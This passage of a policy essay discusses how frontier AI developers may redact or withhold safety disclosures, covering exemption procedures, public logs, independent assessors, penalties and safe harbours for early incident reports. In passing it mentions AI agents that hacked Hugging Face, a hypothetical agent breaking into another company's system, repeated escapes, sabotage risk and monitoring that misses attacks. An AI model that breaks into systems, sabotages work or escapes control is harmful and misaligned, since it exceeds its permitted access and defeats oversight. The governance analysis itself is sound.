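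Delay is a further problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which a federal centre must evaluate models before release, but developers may release them anyway if the centre misses its deadline. The check then depends on whether the centre has enough staff to finish on time. An exemption rule also needs a default for missed deadlines, and it should favour the mistake that is easier to correct. If the authority hasn't ruled in time, the disputed details should stay out of the public version, because nobody can recall them once they are published. But the developer should already have disclosed them to the authority, in person if they are too dangerous for the authority to store.

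Leaving the decision to developers is defensible. Singer and colleagues explain that California's law relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies verify what they say. Verification is the weaker part of this arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since set standards for AI auditors, but these don't require anyone to hire one. In practice, the state's rule on redactions lets developers decide almost alone.

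The power to decide exemptions should be divided according to who has the relevant knowledge. The legislature should set the permitted grounds for exemption and the duties that have no exemption. The regulator should write rules for whole classes of information. A developer can apply those rules to ordinary redactions immediately, with an auditor checking them afterwards. But a developer that wants to skip a dangerous-capability evaluation should have to ask the regulator first, because an auditor can restore redacted text later but can't recover results from a test that was never run.

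### Reasons, logs and expiry dates

Whoever decides that an exemption applies should have to write down why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a five-part form for researchers who want to withhold hazardous material. A review committee has to complete and sign the form, and a missing part is a reason to refuse the request. The form could also work for the virus study's transcripts, and a legislature could adapt it for tests that cost too much.

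| Part of the form | The virus study's transcripts | A counterpart for a test that costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | Novices, who could follow the answers that experts marked correct | Who would have used the result, and for what decision |
| How plausible and how large the harm is | Possibly many deaths, if the advice works in a laboratory | How likely the result was to change that decision |
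| Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk | Delete the prompts and answers, and show them to an official in person | Whether a smaller trial, a shared one or public funding would do |
| The level of disclosure | A public report with redactions, and the full record for approved reviewers | What the developer will report instead |
| When to reconsider | In 12 months, or when the answers become common knowledge | At the next major release, or when the price falls by half |

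The fourth part refers to four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for approved outsiders only, and delayed release. Even when they delay release, the researchers must immediately announce that the material exists and why they are withholding it.

Each decision also produces an entry in a public log that states the level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision, and the names of the people who signed it. This addresses Dye's problem, because readers learn that a result exists and why the developer withheld it. The IASB's rule on undue cost or effort similarly requires a company to disclose that it used the exemption. As with redactions, a developer should withhold the same details whatever the result, so that the log doesn't reveal to attackers which models are dangerous.

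An expiry date works best if the exemption lapses automatically and the developer has to argue for renewal. Otherwise, outsiders have to argue for ending it, and they may not know it exists. The exemption can then persist from habit, as the FDA's secret summaries of device injuries did for two decades.

Navaie would also let outsiders challenge a restriction as too broad, a committee as too close to the researchers, or an exemption that is past its review date. A new committee would then decide, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the original decision. This requirement is weak because a committee with half its old members could deadlock. The lead researcher also sits on the first committee. For a legal exemption, the developer should present its case but not vote on it, and nobody should hear an appeal against their own decision. Finding enough qualified people would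 be hard in such a small field, but even two outsiders would be better than the original panel.

The procedure has had little testing. Navaie wrote it for research claims, not for law, and has published only pilot checks of the wider code it belongs to. One of these suggests why such a code is needed. In a sample of ten papers on AI alignment, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. One person also classified all the papers.

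### Assessors who see the full record

Someone who has read the passages a developer withheld can judge whether its public reasons for withholding them are true. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the report's five redactions on four questions: what kind of information they covered, whether the stated reason was right, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

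METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk. It also found two small faults. Anthropic had described one commercially sensitive passage as intellectual property when it contained none, and could have released part of another with little harm. Readers learn much more from these findings than they would from a bare attestation under the STREAM standard.

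Full access can help the developer too. METR withdrew or softened several criticisms after Anthropic answered its questions privately. For example, METR had doubted Anthropic's evidence that training did not reward the model for seeking power, but considered the objection less serious after seeing more results.

But METR reviewed only the text that Anthropic had visibly redacted. It did not judge whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared with it privately. A developer can avoid redacting awkward information by leaving it out of the report from the start, and readers will not see that anything is missing. An assessor therefore needs to compare the report with the underlying test records and say which important facts it omits.

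### No removing a finding because it is unfavourable

The limits on redaction matter most when outsiders write the report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, examine independent evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They recommend giving the developer a short period to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. They draw on limits proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions.

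This rule is hard to apply because an unfavourable finding is often sensitive as well. Disclosing that a monitoring system misses a quarter of attacks, for example, would embarrass the company and encourage attackers. The solution is to report the finding without the details that make it dangerous. The company could disclose that its monitoring has a serious gap it has not yet closed, but leave out how to exploit it. If even that would invite attacks, the company could ask for a delay until it has fixed the gap, with a fixed end date so that a slow repair doesn't postpone disclosure indefinitely.

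Current practice falls well short of the rule. Charnock and colleagues point out that when METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach, the agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. In METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic could veto publication entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing and did not use the veto, but METR wants future agreements to drop it.

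A veto does less damage if readers know about the review. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Charnock and colleagues describe an "exit clause" under which a company could block the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers would then know that the company had a result and, as in Grossman and Milgrom's models, would infer from its silence that the result was bad. They would still not learn which flaw to repair, which is a good reason to prefer the narrow redaction right.

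A company can also withhold information by limiting what outsiders may examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That is shorter than the 18 days Mission Local reported, and neither period includes the first warning signs in May. Many of the key events happened that week, and investigators with six days on site had to limit their scope. But a rule about redactions does not cover facts that no assessor was allowed to see. For serious incidents, the regulator should set the dates and questions, or at least be able to extend them. GovAI would make independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

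Assessors also need protection. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften a report on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, requiring assessors to wait before taking a job with a company they assessed, and having the developer promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

### Penalties for false claims

A developer that falsely claims an exemption should lose more than it gained. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failures of transparency, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers that misleading disclosures can bring civil liability and advises them not to redact so much that a disclosure loses its value.

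These sums are small beside the possible gains. In the earlier example, the authority delayed a release because of an alarming virus study, and the delay cost the developer $40 million. If a false claim of secrecy avoided that cost and had a one-in-four chance of being found out, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to deter it. A $1 million fine would not be enough even if detection were certain, though lawsuits and lost trust would add to the developer's losses.

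One solution is to raise the maximum penalty. Another is to require a developer that abused an exemption to get approval, for several years, before withholding anything. This would not affect an honest developer, and it would hurt a frequent user of exemptions most. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests a third option, in which developers joining a voluntary reporting scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. A legislature could require a similar deposit from developers that want to apply exemptions themselves. Penalties should apply to false statements but not to reasonable errors of judgment, because otherwise lawyers will advise developers to disclose dangerous details to be safe.

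### Safe harbours for early reports

Penalties for concealment may also lead a developer that discovers a problem late to stay silent because that seems safer. To counter this, IAPS supports a safe harbour, meaning lighter legal consequences for a company that reports early and candidly.

The usual objection to safe harbours is that they weaken accountability. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give force to a developer's other duties. A hypothetical case shows when the objection is right. Suppose an AI agent has broken into another company's system. Reporting the break-in would cost the developer $4 million in fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. If the developer stays silent, there is a 25% chance that the break-in will be discovered anyway and cost it $10 million, so the expected cost of silence is $2.5 million.

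| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | What the developer does | What the incident costs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $4 million | $2.5 million | Stays silent | $2.5 million |
| Broad safe harbour | $1 million | $2.5 million | Reports | $1 million |
| Narrow safe harbour | $2.4 million | $2.5 million | Reports | $2.4 million |
| Audits that double the chance of discovery | $4 million | $5 million | Reports | $4 million |

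The last column shows the developer's incentive to prevent the next incident. Both safe harbours obtain the report, but the broad one removes more than half of that incentive, while the narrow one removes almost none. Audits do best in this example because they produce the report and make incidents more expensive, but they cost money and auditors can miss incidents. They also can't produce a report within hours, when other companies might still be able to fix the same vulnerability.

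The narrow version should therefore reduce regulatory fines for discovering a problem late or imperfectly and keep the report out of court, but leave victims free to sue using other evidence. A developer should qualify only if it preserves its logs, answers follow-up questions, and reports the problem before it learns that a journalist, a victim or an employee is about to. A good further condition would be GovAI's recommendation that developers plan their repairs and that someone check they carry them out. A company that reports the same escape three times without fixing the cause is no longer giving useful warnings and should lose the protection on the third report.
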